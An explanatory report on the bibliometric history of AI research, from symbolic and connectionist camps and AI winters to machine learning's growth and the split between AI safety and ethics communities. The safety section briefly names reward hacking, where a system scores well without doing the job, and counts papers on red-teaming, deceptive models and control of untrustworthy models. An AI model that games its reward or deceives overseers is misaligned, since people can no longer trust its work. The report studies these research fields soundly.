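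McCarthy, Minsky, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell are at the core of the symbolic community, and David Rumelhart, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton are at the core of the connectionist one. The symbolic community also includes Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, philosophers who argued against symbolic AI, because papers that discuss McCarthy's ideas tend to cite his critics too. Co-citation groups people who take part in the same debate, whether or not they agree. The connectionist community includes Leo Breiman and Vladimir Vapnik, whose statistical methods competed with neural networks, so "machine learning" would be a more accurate name for it.

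To track the balance between the camps over time, Cardon and colleagues built two larger collections by searching for technical terms. Terms such as "expert system", "Prolog" and "minimax" found 65,522 symbolic publications, and terms such as "perceptron", "backprop" and "deep learning" found 106,278 connectionist ones. Only 27,656 publications in the whole index mentioned "artificial intelligence", so a search for that phrase would have found at most 26% of the connectionist publications.

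They then plotted the ratio of cited connectionist publications to cited symbolic ones from 1935 to 2005. Connectionist work led in the 1940s and 1950s, in the days of cybernetics. Symbolic work gained ground from the early 1960s and stayed ahead until the early 1990s. By the mid-1990s, connectionist work clearly dominated again.

Neural networks took the lead in the mid-1990s, well before their success in image recognition in 2012, probably because the curve dates works by when they appeared, not by when they were cited. It must do so at least at the start, because connectionist work already leads in the 1940s, before any of the connectionist search terms existed. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's 1943 model of the neuron counts for the 1940s even when a 2017 deep-learning paper cites it. The lead in the 1990s may likewise partly reflect later deep-learning researchers' interest in papers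 from that decade. The connectionist collection is also 1.6 times the size of the symbolic one, which would tilt the ratio towards connectionism in every period. The search terms add some noise too, since statisticians also use "minimax".

### AI winters in paper counts

Histories of AI describe two periods of reduced funding and low confidence, known as AI winters, which Audibert and colleagues date to 1974–1980 and 1987–2000. Their counts of conference papers give a rough idea of how much the winters affected publication. In the table, NeurIPS is the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, which began in 1987 as a meeting on neural networks and related topics.

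| Year | IJCAI papers | NeurIPS papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 77 | – |
| 1975 | 141 | – |
| 1977 | 200 | – |
| 1981 | 106 | – |
| 1983 | 233 | – |
| 1985 | 257 | – |
| 1987 | 301 | 90 |
| 1989 | 270 | 101 |
| 1991 | 190 | 144 |
| 1993 | 137 | 158 |
| 1995 | 275 | 152 |
| 1997 | 183 | 150 |
| 1999 | 203 | 150 |

IJCAI grew 2.6-fold between 1973 and 1977, in the middle of the first winter. The 1981 figure is much lower, but the winter isn't the only possible explanation. American researchers had their own national conference, now called AAAI, from 1980, and the 1977 proceedings included items only a page long. The winter's effect may also have been delayed, because researchers keep publishing for some years after a grant ends.

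The second winter is easier to see. Between 1987 and 1993, IJCAI shrank by 54% and NeurIPS grew by 76%, and together they published a quarter fewer papers. Audibert and colleagues suggest that disappointment with expert systems may have brought on this winter, and that explanation fits a decline at the general AI conference and growth at the neural-network one. But the winter supposedly had five years left in 1993, and IJCAI doubled in the next two.

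Conference paper counts depend heavily on the organizers' decisions. NeurIPS published between 150 and 152 papers every year from 1995 to 2000, apparently because it limited the number of places. The number of submissions would be a better guide to how much research people were doing. The IJCAI figures are approximate because Audibert and colleagues got them from a script that counted links on the proceedings pages.

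### Who ranks highest at the conferences

The same study built citation and collaboration networks for 13 conferences on AI and neighbouring subjects, starting with the 1969 IJCAI. It drew 89,102 papers from these conferences out of a 2019 dataset of 4.1 million computer science papers. Audibert and colleagues kept only the 486,373 references from one conference paper to another, about 5.5 per paper. They then ranked papers and authors by several measures of centrality, which is how important a paper's or author's position in the network is.

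The simplest measure is the number of citations. PageRank, which Google's founders devised for web pages, gives a citation more weight if it comes from an important paper and less if the citing paper has a long reference list. The formula is

PR(u) = q/n + (1 − q) × the sum of PR(v)/r(v) over all papers v that cite u

where *n* is the number of papers, r(v) is the number of references in paper *v*, and *q* is usually 0.15. Take the example of the papers A to F, in which A has four citations, B has three, and C and D have one each. If the uncited papers E and F score 1, then D scores 1.3, C scores 1.4, B scores 2.3 and A scores 5.0. C beats D because the paper that cites C has only two references to share its weight between, while the one that cites D has three. A has just one more citation than B but more than twice the score, because B and C cite nothing except A and pass all their weight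 on to it. References point backwards in time, so PageRank tends to favour old papers.

Betweenness counts how many of the shortest routes between other papers pass through a given paper. In the same example, E and A are the only pair that needs an intermediate step, and the route can go through either B or C. B and C therefore tie, although B has three citations and C has one. Papers that connect different areas of work can score highly on betweenness even if they have few citations.

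These measures put different authors first:

| Author | Rank by citations | Rank by PageRank | Rank by betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Zisserman | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Andrew Ng | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Takeo Kanade | 16 | 1 | 14 |

Zisserman and Kanade work on computer vision and Ng on machine learning. Before them, Harry Pople, who worked on AI in medicine, ranked first by PageRank from at least 1977 until 2001. Newcomers can still rise quickly, as Ng did from 974th in 2001 to second by 2014. Hans Moravec's one-page 1977 paper on helping a robot to see and avoid obstacles has ranked first among papers by PageRank since 2001.

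No one who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on AI appears near the top of the author rankings. Audibert and colleagues think this is because the winners published little at these conferences and owe their reputations to a few very influential works. Their dataset has only two papers by Minsky. Another reason is that the rankings leave out references to work outside the dataset, including journal articles, which received about half the citations in NeurIPS papers in the 1980s and early 1990s. Cardon's co-citation map, which can include people cited for books and journal articles, has Minsky, McCarthy, Simon and Newell at the core of the symbolic camp.

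Citation rankings give evidence of the shift between the camps. Up to 1985, most of the top-ranked papers were about reasoning, problem solving and symbolic learning. By 2019, three of the top five were about computer vision and two about language. Some of this change comes from the choice of conferences, as three of the 13 specialize in vision and three in language.

### Debts and courtesies

Every reference counts the same in all these networks, but authors cite for different reasons. A reference can credit an idea that the new paper uses or develops. It can also be a courtesy to a famous paper, a colleague or a possible reviewer that made no difference to the research. Self-citations can be either. Audibert and colleagues found that authors at the AI conferences cite themselves more and more often, but a plain citation graph cannot show whether they are building on their earlier work or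 advertising it.

Jeong, Marinelli and colleagues (2026), in *The backbone of science*, tried to separate the references a paper builds on from the rest. They gave a language model the full text of arXiv papers from five fields, including natural language processing, and asked it to pick out the important references. The text identified references only by number, so the model could not choose papers because they were famous. One prompt asked for references that explain the background and motivation of the research, and another asked for those that inspired the paper. Neither prompt limited how many the model could choose.

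The 6,990 papers on natural language processing made 22,711 references to one another. The model kept 19.9% of them under the background prompt and 21.1% under the inspiration prompt, which reduced the average from 3.2 references per paper to about 0.7. In the other fields it kept between 16% and 27%. The two prompts often selected different references. Among natural language processing papers where at least one prompt selected several references, only about 30% of the selected references were chosen under both. In network science, 484 papers cite an article that introduced a popular algorithm for finding communities. The model marked that article as an inspiration for 146 of them and as important background for 67.

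Papers with many citations in the full network also tended to have many in the reduced one. In natural language processing, the correlation was 0.93 for the background prompt and 0.95 for the inspiration prompt. Jeong and colleagues concluded that ordinary citation counts reliably reflect relative impact despite all the marginal references. Their control weakens this conclusion, because keeping the same number of references from each paper at random produced citation counts that had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's. A random fifth of the references therefore ranks papers in much the same way as the fifth the model chose. The agreement is reassuring for anyone who uses citation counts, but it does little to show that the model found the work each paper actually drew on.

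The same control helps to test whether courtesies create the camps. Jeong and colleagues measured how clearly each network divides into communities, on a scale where 0 means no real division and 1 a very strong one. For natural language processing, the score fell from 0.72 in the full network to 0.08 in the networks reduced to the model's choices, and to 0.05 and 0.06 in the random selections. The random selections also scored lower than the model's choices in the other four fields. Most of the fall therefore comes from having fewer references. The researchers suggested that marginal references may be more concentrated within subtopics than important ones are. But if courtesies held the communities together, a random selection, which would consist mostly of courtesies, should have preserved them better than the model's choices did.

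These results come from one main model and a manual check of a few dozen papers. The data is from arXiv, so it cannot show directly how much courtesy shaped the old division between symbolic and connectionist AI.

A different approach is to keep the references and label them. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intern-Atlas*, used a language model to sort references from 1.03 million AI papers, published between 1965 and 2025, into seven relations:

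| Relation | What the citing paper does with the cited method |
|---|---|
| Extends | Adds a new capability or component to it |
| Improves | Makes an existing part better without changing the core |
| Replaces | Swaps an essential part for a different kind of mechanism |
| Adapts | Moves it to a new subject, type of data or task |
| Uses component | Borrows it as a supporting part |
| Compares | Uses it only as a baseline or rival |
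| Background | Mentions it for context or motivation |

The result has 9.4 million labelled references. To trace how methods descend from one another, Wu and colleagues use only the first four relations, leaving out borrowed components because using a tool is different from developing it further. This produces a family tree of methods in which the transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models, has descendants such as BERT and GPT for language and the Vision Transformer for images.

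The labels are biased towards substantive relations because the prompt told the model to choose one over "background" in borderline cases. A second pass extracted quotations from the citing paper as evidence, and a program discarded any link whose quotations did not appear in the text. This check catches invented quotations, but not real ones that the model misread.

Wu and colleagues tested the graph against 30 survey articles that describe how AI methods developed. The graph contained 91.0% of the methods in the surveys, and for 89.7% of the relations between methods it had a path from one to the other. Of these paths, 92.0% had the right meaning, so the graph correctly reproduced about 83% of the relations. That is a good result for well-known methods, but it does not measure the accuracy of the millions of other labels. Matches were also easier to find because a path can have several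 steps.

Even with labels, a method's ancestry is hard to trace through the citation graph. A standard search that kept the ten most promising routes at each stage recovered 23% of the steps in the surveys' lineages. Wu and colleagues designed a search for the task that samples many routes and favours plausible gaps between publication dates, and it recovered 79%.

None of the seven relations covers disagreement, either. If a paper cites a method to argue that it can never work, as Dreyfus argued of symbolic AI, the citation would probably be labeled "background", along with citations made out of courtesy.

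## 2012 to 2024: faster growth and the dominance of machine learning

Neural networks and related methods had overtaken symbolic ones by the mid-1990s, but most AI papers date from the era of deep learning, in which researchers train networks with many layers on large amounts of data. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) dates the start of this era to December 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky and his colleagues presented AlexNet, a network that made far fewer errors than its rivals on ImageNet, a large test of image recognition. In 2013 Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded a conference on deep learning, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

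### Tenfold every six years

Tang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, analysed 116,813 preprints posted in eight arXiv categories between 1993 and 2019 and found that the number posted each year grew about tenfold every six years. Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, used four categories and found that the number of papers per month doubled about every 23 months.

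These rates are nearly the same. A tenfold increase takes 3.32 doublings, which at 23 months each is 76 months, or 6.4 years. Tang's figure is equivalent to yearly growth of 47%, and Krenn's to 44%.

A third arXiv count also fits a doubling time of 23 months. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, found that 94% of the AI papers posted by August 2020 had appeared after 2012. At that rate, the total would double four times in the 92 months from January 2013 to August 2020. Papers from those months would then make up 15 of every 16, or about 94%.

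The agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because all three teams counted largely the same papers on arXiv. All three figures therefore include any growth that came from researchers starting to post their work there. Tenfold growth every six years also doesn't hold for the whole period. According to Tang and colleagues, AI preprints arrived 148 times as fast in 2019 as in 1994, which averages out to tenfold growth every 11.5 years. Tenfold growth every six years would have meant an increase of nearly 15,000 times. The six-year figure describes only the steep part of the curve, and it predates the surge in submissions that began in 2022.

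Conference papers provide a check on arXiv counts, since they are counted whether or not their authors use arXiv. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. All five subfields it compares grew markedly faster after 2015, so the acceleration was real, even if arXiv counts overstate its size.

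Much of the growth came from new people. Tang and colleagues counted 46,097 authors who posted their first AI preprint in 2019, which is 29% of everyone who had ever posted one. Some were presumably experienced researchers who were new only to arXiv. The average wait for a paper's first citation also fell, from about 1.5 years in 2000–2007 to between 0.1 and 0.2 years in 2019. The 2019 figure is too low because the team collected its data in 2020, before some 2019 papers had received their first citation.

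### A network of concepts

Krenn and colleagues counted papers as a first step toward predicting what AI researchers would work on next. To make the predictions, they built a network of concepts. A program extracted key phrases from the titles and abstracts of 143,000 arXiv papers from 1992 to 2020, and after some cleaning by hand they had 64,719 concepts, such as "decision tree" and "neural network". They linked two concepts whenever a title or abstract mentioned both, and gave the link the paper's date.

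Unlike citations, these links have no direction. Any two concepts can become linked at any time, and later papers can link them again. The network also fills up much faster than a citation graph, because a paper that mentions ten concepts can create 45 links at once. By the end it had 17.9 million links, with each concept linked to about 553 others on average, but more than 99% of the possible pairs had never appeared together.

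The concept with the most links changed over the years:

| Year it took the lead | Concept with the most links |
|---|---|
| 1994 | decision tree |
| 1996 | machine learning |
| 2000 | logic program |
| 2005 | neural network |
| 2011 | experimental result |
| 2013 | machine learning |
| 2015 | neural network |

The term "logic program", from symbolic AI, still ranked first in 2000, when arXiv had so few AI papers that a small group of logicians could put it there.

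Krenn and colleagues also found that the network became more centralized. One sign was the clustering coefficient, which measures how often two concepts linked to the same third concept are also linked to each other. It fell from 0.92 in 1999 to 0.65 in 2013. They suggested that a few methods such as deep learning had come to dominate, or that researchers had started to use terms more consistently. The coefficient also falls as papers accumulate, whether or not the field is narrowing. All the concepts in one abstract are linked to one another, so a concept that has appeared in only one paper has a coefficient of 1, and the average drops as concepts appear in more papers.

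The team tested prediction on 10 million pairs of concepts that no paper had yet combined. Ten methods ranked the pairs by how likely a paper was to combine them within one, three or five years. Each method's score was the chance that it ranked a pair that was later combined above one that was not, so guessing scores 50%. The best methods reached 93%, and exceeded 99.5% for pairs that at least three papers later combined.

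A score of 93% means that a successful pair ranked, on average, above 93% of the failures, not that 93% of the predictions came true. Only 1–3% of the pairs ever came together. If it was 2%, then 200,000 pairs succeeded and 9.8 million did not, and a successful pair had an average of 686,000 failures ranked above it. The list is far better than guesswork but contains many false leads.

One of the simplest methods was preferential attachment, which here meant adding up the links the two concepts already had. It beat some of the trained models, but never the best ones. AI researchers seem to mostly combine concepts that are already popular, which makes their next topics fairly predictable. The links don't measure whether the new combinations were any good, since a link counts the same whether its paper is a breakthrough or a failure.

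### How big is machine learning?

Machine learning was a topic of 76% of AI papers in 2024, based on data in Stanford HAI's 2026 report, the best-known breakdown of AI by subfield. The 37% figure in the report's text is machine learning's share of topic labels, and a paper can have several. For example, a paper that trains a neural network to find tumours in scans could be labelled machine learning, computer vision and pattern recognition. The ten topics in the report's chart add up to 529,160 labels on 257,890 papers, or about two each, so machine learning's share of papers is about twice its share of labels.

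| Topic | Papers in 2024 | Share of labels | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 195,890 | 37.0% | 76% |
| Computer vision | 118,490 | 22.4% | 46% |
| Pattern recognition | 59,050 | 11.2% | 23% |
| Natural language processing | 52,990 | 10.0% | 21% |
| Generative AI | 34,210 | 6.5% | 13% |
| Knowledge-based systems | 20,590 | 3.9% | 8% |
| Evolutionary computation | 17,460 | 3.3% | 7% |
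| Multi-agent systems | 13,970 | 2.6% | 5% |
| Logic and reasoning | 11,500 | 2.2% | 4% |
| Robotics | 5,010 | 0.9% | 2% |

The subfield shares change when papers are sorted differently. Tang and colleagues, who also allowed several labels per paper, put 65% of arXiv's AI preprints up to 2019 under machine learning and 32.5% under deep learning, which they treated as a separate category. Li and colleagues assigned each paper to a single subfield based on its conference. Computer vision was the largest, with 27% of papers, followed by general AI conferences (23%), machine learning (22%), the web and information retrieval (22%) and natural language processing (7%). Under this method, a paper that introduces a new neural network at a vision conference counts only as vision. The dataset also excludes papers without a digital identifier, which may partly explain the small share for natural language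 processing.

Machine learning makes up 22%, 37% or 76% of AI papers, depending on how papers are counted. The 76% figure is the relevant one for the claim that machine learning dominates the field, because it includes every paper that has anything to do with machine learning.

### Growing and shrinking topics

Up to 2020, computer vision and language topics gained the most on arXiv, as deep learning had plenty of images and text to learn from. Klinger and colleagues also found growth in security and privacy, robotics, search and recommendation, and the effects of AI on society. The share of topics typical of arXiv's "artificial intelligence" category, many of them symbolic, fell, as did the shares of statistical methods outside deep learning and, oddly, of the neural computing category. Klinger's team attributed this last decline to deep-learning researchers working in application areas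 such as vision.

Topics also rose and fell within machine learning. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) measures each topic's growth by dividing the number of papers in 2022–2024 by the number in 2019–2021. Seven of the ten fastest-growing topics were in computer vision, among them diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Work on large language models grew 2.4-fold. The five topics whose paper counts fell most were all in machine learning: classical inference, the theory of fairness, learning from recorded decisions, the training of deep networks, and learning on graphs.

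*Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that by 2025, work on models that combine images with language made up 39.5% of papers at CVPR, the main vision conference, and 40.7% at ICLR. Work on graph networks and meta-learning (teaching a model how to learn) declined or stalled at the conferences it covers. The survey's explanation is that such ideas are still used in larger systems but are no longer the subject of the papers that use them.

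According to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, grew steadily from 138 papers at five large conferences in 2017. Papers on large language models rose from almost none to about 1,296 in 2025, overtaking those on reinforcement learning during 2024.

Li and colleagues saw the subfields merging. They turned each paper's text into a list of numbers and, for each period, drew a two-dimensional map with similar papers near each other. From 2000 to 2009 the subfields formed separate patches. By 2020–2024 machine learning had spread through the middle, vision and language research touched, and the map was one dense mass. Distances on these maps are only approximate because many dimensions are reduced to two. The later maps also contain far more papers, which would fill the gaps between patches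 even if the subjects stayed as far apart as before.

### Has AI research narrowed?

Klinger and colleagues asked whether growth had widened the range of AI research or concentrated it on deep learning. They began with about 89,000 papers in four arXiv categories and added papers from elsewhere whose abstracts used AI terms unusually often. They then used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur in the same abstracts, to identify 750 topics. After discarding 193 that were too generic or hard to interpret, they measured diversity in three ways.

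Balance is how evenly papers are spread over topics. One version is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares of all topics, which goes up as papers become more concentrated. The Rao–Stirling index also takes account of how different the topics are:

RS = the sum of p(i) × p(j) × d(i, j) over all ordered pairs of topics *i* and *j*

Here p(i) is the share of papers on topic *i*, and d(i, j) is the distance between topics *i* and *j*, which is small if they often occur in the same papers. The index is the average distance between the topics of two papers picked at random. Weitzman's measure joins the topics into a tree, nearest first, and adds up the distances at which they join, without using the shares.

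Suppose there are three topics, with neural vision and neural language 0.2 apart and logic 0.9 from both.

| Shares of vision, language and logic | Herfindahl | Rao–Stirling | Weitzman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.1 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.42 | 0.24 | 1.1 |
| 45%, 10%, 45% | 0.42 | 0.46 | 1.1 |

The two uneven cases have the same Herfindahl index. But the Rao–Stirling index is about half as high in the case where vision and language have 90% of the papers as in the other case, because those two topics are so similar. Weitzman's measure stays the same as long as anyone still works on logic.

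Diversity measured by balance and Rao–Stirling rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising around 2017. Weitzman's measure rose and levelled off earlier. The pattern was much the same when the team defined AI papers by citations, used a different topic model, or sampled 1,000 papers from each year, though some versions showed a decline at the end. The evidence mainly shows a plateau above the 2012 level, so "narrowing" is a strong word for it. The team rescaled every curve to its own average and spread, so the charts show when diversity changed but not by how much.

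### Companies and the pull of deep learning

A fast-growing field may stop diversifying partly because success with one method attracts investment that improves it further. Chips designed for video games happened to suit deep learning, which attracted money for more data, chips and software, and these made deep learning still more attractive. Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare their systems, have a similar effect. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports Koch and Peterson's argument that researchers who need record scores to publish well will find it safest to improve a proven method. Koch and Peterson partly blamed benchmarks for the rapid decline, around 2014, of approaches such as support vector machines and Bayesian networks.

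Klinger's team found that companies took part in AI research on arXiv about ten times as often as in arXiv's other subjects. In samples of 1,000 papers from after 2015, those with a company author were less diverse on every measure. Company papers concentrated on language, vision, advertising, recommendation and the hardware for large models, while universities did relatively more on health, law and ethics. But the institutions with the narrowest research included MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon as well as Google and Microsoft, and those universities were among the companies' most frequent partners.

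The evidence is weaker for individual organizations. Klinger's team compared 188 of them in 18 analyses, which used different measures and settings and adjusted for how much each organization published. Companies' research was narrower in 15 of the analyses, but the gap was more than twice its standard error in only five.

Company papers got about twice as many citations as others, and a little over twice as many after adjusting for year and topic. That would give companies more influence than their number of papers suggests. Frank, in *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications*, similarly described scientific impact in AI as becoming less diverse as companies took over from universities. But citations do not prove that companies steered the field, since researchers may cite Google's papers because they are useful for work the researchers would have done anyway.

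### Is concentration a bad thing?

The OECD's essay on the study, *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, acknowledges that concentration may simply have kept researchers from wasting effort on dead ends. Klinger and colleagues also granted that some diversity may come from scholars who keep using old methods out of habit or because they lack the skills and computers for new ones.

They argued for diversity because deep learning needs a lot of data and energy and is unreliable in unfamiliar situations, and alternatives protect against these weaknesses. Fields with little data, such as education, may need other methods, and new ideas often come from mixing traditions. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined deep learning with an older technique of searching through possible moves. The OECD essay adds that investing only in one family of methods is risky,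 even if it is the best one.

Deep learning's progress since 2020 has strengthened the efficiency argument, because the most capable AI systems now use the approach on which researchers concentrated. No one knows what the neglected methods would have achieved with the same money and hardware. The best example against such concentration is neural networks, which were neglected after 1969 and could be revived only because some researchers kept working on them.

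### Evidence from the years since

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) measured diversity without a topic model. They compared the words and technical terms in the full texts of pairs of papers and scored the distance between them from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). The average distance between computer science papers on arXiv fell almost linearly from 2015 to 2025, while it hardly changed in mathematics and physics. The fall began years before ChatGPT and slowed slightly after 2021. The team attributed it to computer scientists gathering around deep learning and, later, generative AI.

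This looks like the narrowing that Klinger and colleagues suspected, but it covers all of computer science. If AI's share of the papers rose from a fifth to two fifths, the chance that two randomly chosen papers were both about AI would rise from 4% to 16%. The average distance between papers would then fall even if AI research stayed just as varied.

The writing has also become more uniform. Bekkerman and colleagues found that the share of computer science papers with the same five sections in the same order rose from 25% to 55% over the decade. In medicine and biology, much of an apparent loss of diversity disappeared once the team removed 105 stock phrases on subjects such as licences and author contributions. They did not do this for computer science, so some of the similarity there may be in how researchers write rather than in what they study.

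## 2016 to 2026: how safety and ethics research became separate communities

A topic count shows which subjects are gaining papers, but not whether researchers in neighbouring subjects work together or read one another's work. AI safety and AI ethics are a good test case because both are young fields that deal with how AI can go wrong, and several teams have counted their papers and mapped their authors.

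AI safety and AI ethics research both took shape from the mid-2010s, as AI systems came into practical use, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026). AI safety researchers try to make sure that highly capable systems do what people intend and don't cause catastrophes. An influential early agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), listed five problems, including reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing the job. AI ethics researchers study the harm that AI does to people, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions that people can't appeal. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis programs made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The same year, AI ethics gained two conferences of its own, now called FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency)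 and AIES (on AI, ethics and society).

### Counting both fields

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, looked for safety and ethics papers among the 69,290 main-track papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four cover AI or machine learning in general (NeurIPS, ICLR, AAAI and ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning). Three cover natural language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL), and three cover ethics and society (FAccT, AIES and the smaller EAAMO).

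Silva used language models to sort the papers by title and abstract. The first model put each paper into one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. Doubtful cases went to ethics or safety, because a later step could remove a paper but not bring one back. A second model then checked the 8,374 papers in those two classes and discarded any that treated safety or ethics as a side issue, which left 6,408.

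| | 2020 | 2025 | Share of accepted papers | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 34 | 1,282 | 0.5% to 6.4% | 11 months |
| Ethics | 318 | 1,213 | 4.6% to 6.0% | 2.6 years |
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | – | 3.3 years |

Safety research grew mostly after 2023, from 160 papers that year to 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. The two fields also differ in where they publish. About 97% of safety papers appeared at the machine learning and language conferences, compared with 66% of ethics papers.

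Silva defined safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, because AI companies use a similar definition in their safety policies. The ethics class is broad enough to include methods for training models without exposing personal data, and almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML are about privacy.

To look for errors, Silva had a language model from another developer repeat both steps on samples of the papers. The two models agreed on 98% of papers in the first step, but on 85% when judging which papers treated safety or ethics as a side issue. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46 for that judgment, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One of the researchers then reviewed 131 labels on which the models disagreed and agreed with the study's label in 73% of them. Nobody checked the cases where both models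 agreed, so shared mistakes would have gone unnoticed.

Errors of this size could not produce a 38-fold increase, but they could easily reverse safety's lead over ethics in 2025, which is only 69 papers across all ten conferences. The lead is much more secure at the seven machine learning and language conferences, with 1,255 safety papers to 836 ethics papers.

### Wider definitions

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports similar results for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of the total in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. This only weakly confirms Silva's count, because both used the same four classes and closely related language models.

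Earlier estimates used a much wider definition. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET, counts research on making AI systems work in the real world with minimal harmful side effects. This includes robustness, explainability and bias, which Silva puts mostly in other classes, but leaves out most work on privacy. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated that safety made up about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, or 2% of AI research. Silva's definition gives 0.9% for 2020 to 2023, even though that figure covers only leading conferences.

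Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that the term "AI safety" had recently expanded beyond existential risks to include issues such as bias, which pleased some safety researchers and annoyed others. Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) used another category, "responsible AI", and counted 992 papers at leading conferences in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024. In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI extended the category to environmental sustainability.

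ETO's series, like the AI Index, is sensitive to changes in the data. ETO estimated that 30% of the articles from 2018–2023, about 13,500, had American authors. ETO's *AI safety*, which covers 2019–2024, lists only 11,829 such articles, 21% of the total. Because the field was growing fast, the drop probably reflects a change in the records or the classifier rather than fewer papers by American researchers.

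### New work or new names

Some of the growth in safety papers may come from relabeling older kinds of work. Under Silva's rules, a study of how to fool an image classifier counts as reliability research, while a study of how to fool a language model counts as safety research. A researcher's work therefore moves into the safety class if they try the same attack on a language model instead of an image classifier.

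Counts depend heavily on such rules. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) had sorted papers from many of the same conferences using a wider definition of safety. Silva found 1,882 of its safety papers in the new dataset, and only 27% of them were safety papers under the narrow definition. Another 31% fell under reliability and explainability, 32% under general machine learning and 10% under ethics. The labels matched much more often for ethics papers, 81% of which kept their label.

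*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counted nine safety papers in 2019, five of them linked to an organization or funder on a list of those active in safety. By 2026, 150 of 954 had such a link, so most of the growth came from people without one. They may have taken up new problems or started describing their usual work as safety, and their affiliations don't show which.

Much of the work is probably new. Silva's safety class includes 422 papers on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and 398 on alignment training, which teaches a model to follow human intentions. Together they make up 38% of the class, and most of this work depends on chat models that did not exist in 2020. ETO's count already includes robustness research, so relabelling that research as "safety" would not raise the total. The total still grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023, doubling about every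 two and a half years. But ETO built its classifier partly from rules of thumb that used the year of publication, which may have exaggerated the growth.

The topics most specific to catastrophic risk hardly appear at the conferences. Silva found 28 papers, or 1.3% of the safety class, on controlling untrustworthy models, deception by models, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological weapons. Agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed systems reason, had six papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025. Safety researchers publish a lot in preprints, reports and blog posts, so conference proceedings understate the amount of this work.

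### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller mainly wanted to find out whether safety and ethics researchers collaborate. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove papers that were not mainly about either field, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

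Roytburg and Miller labeled a paper pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed if it matched both. They gave each author one of the same three labels, based on the keywords of all the author's papers. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together.

In this network, 83.1% of links joined two authors from the same field. This share measures homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Of the links involving a safety author, 73.5% went to another safety author, and the figure for ethics was 68.2%. By these figures, about 47 of every 100 links joined two safety authors, 36 joined two ethics authors and 17 crossed between the fields. If the same authors had chosen partners without regard to field, about 51 of every 100 links would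 have joined authors from the same field.

That arithmetic doesn't include links to mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller must have either left these authors out or assigned each to one side. If they left them out, the 83.1% describes only the half of the authors who had already specialized.

The method also builds in some homophily, because authors get their labels from their papers and co-authors share at least one paper. Two people who wrote all their papers together will always have the same label. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks whose labels they had shuffled at random. Shuffling also removes this built-in similarity, so the comparison makes the separation look more remarkable than it is.

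They then removed the authors with the most connections and measured the homophily again.

| Authors removed | Homophily | Links between the fields |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.1% | 16.9% |
| 100 | 85.8% | 14.2% |
| 200 | 89.7% | 10.3% |
| 400 | 90.7% | 9.3% |

Removing 200 authors, or 4% of the network, reduces the share of links between safety and ethics by almost two fifths. Much of the contact between the two fields therefore depends on a small group of prolific collaborators.

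Roytburg and Miller called the connection between the fields extremely fragile. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics authors, and that share fell to zero after the removal of 100 people. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the share was still 52.9%, and it also fell to zero. Nearly any route through this network depends on its best-connected authors, whether or not it crosses between fields.

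The distances between authors are not very different either. Of the pairs with one safety and one ethics author, 16.9% were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors were that close, so by this measure ethics authors were slightly closer to safety authors than to each other.

### Do ideas cross?

Researchers can read and use work by people they never write papers with. Roytburg and Miller acknowledged this and described their results as a measure of social and institutional separation. Learning whether ideas pass between the safety and ethics communities requires looking at what their papers cite and discuss.

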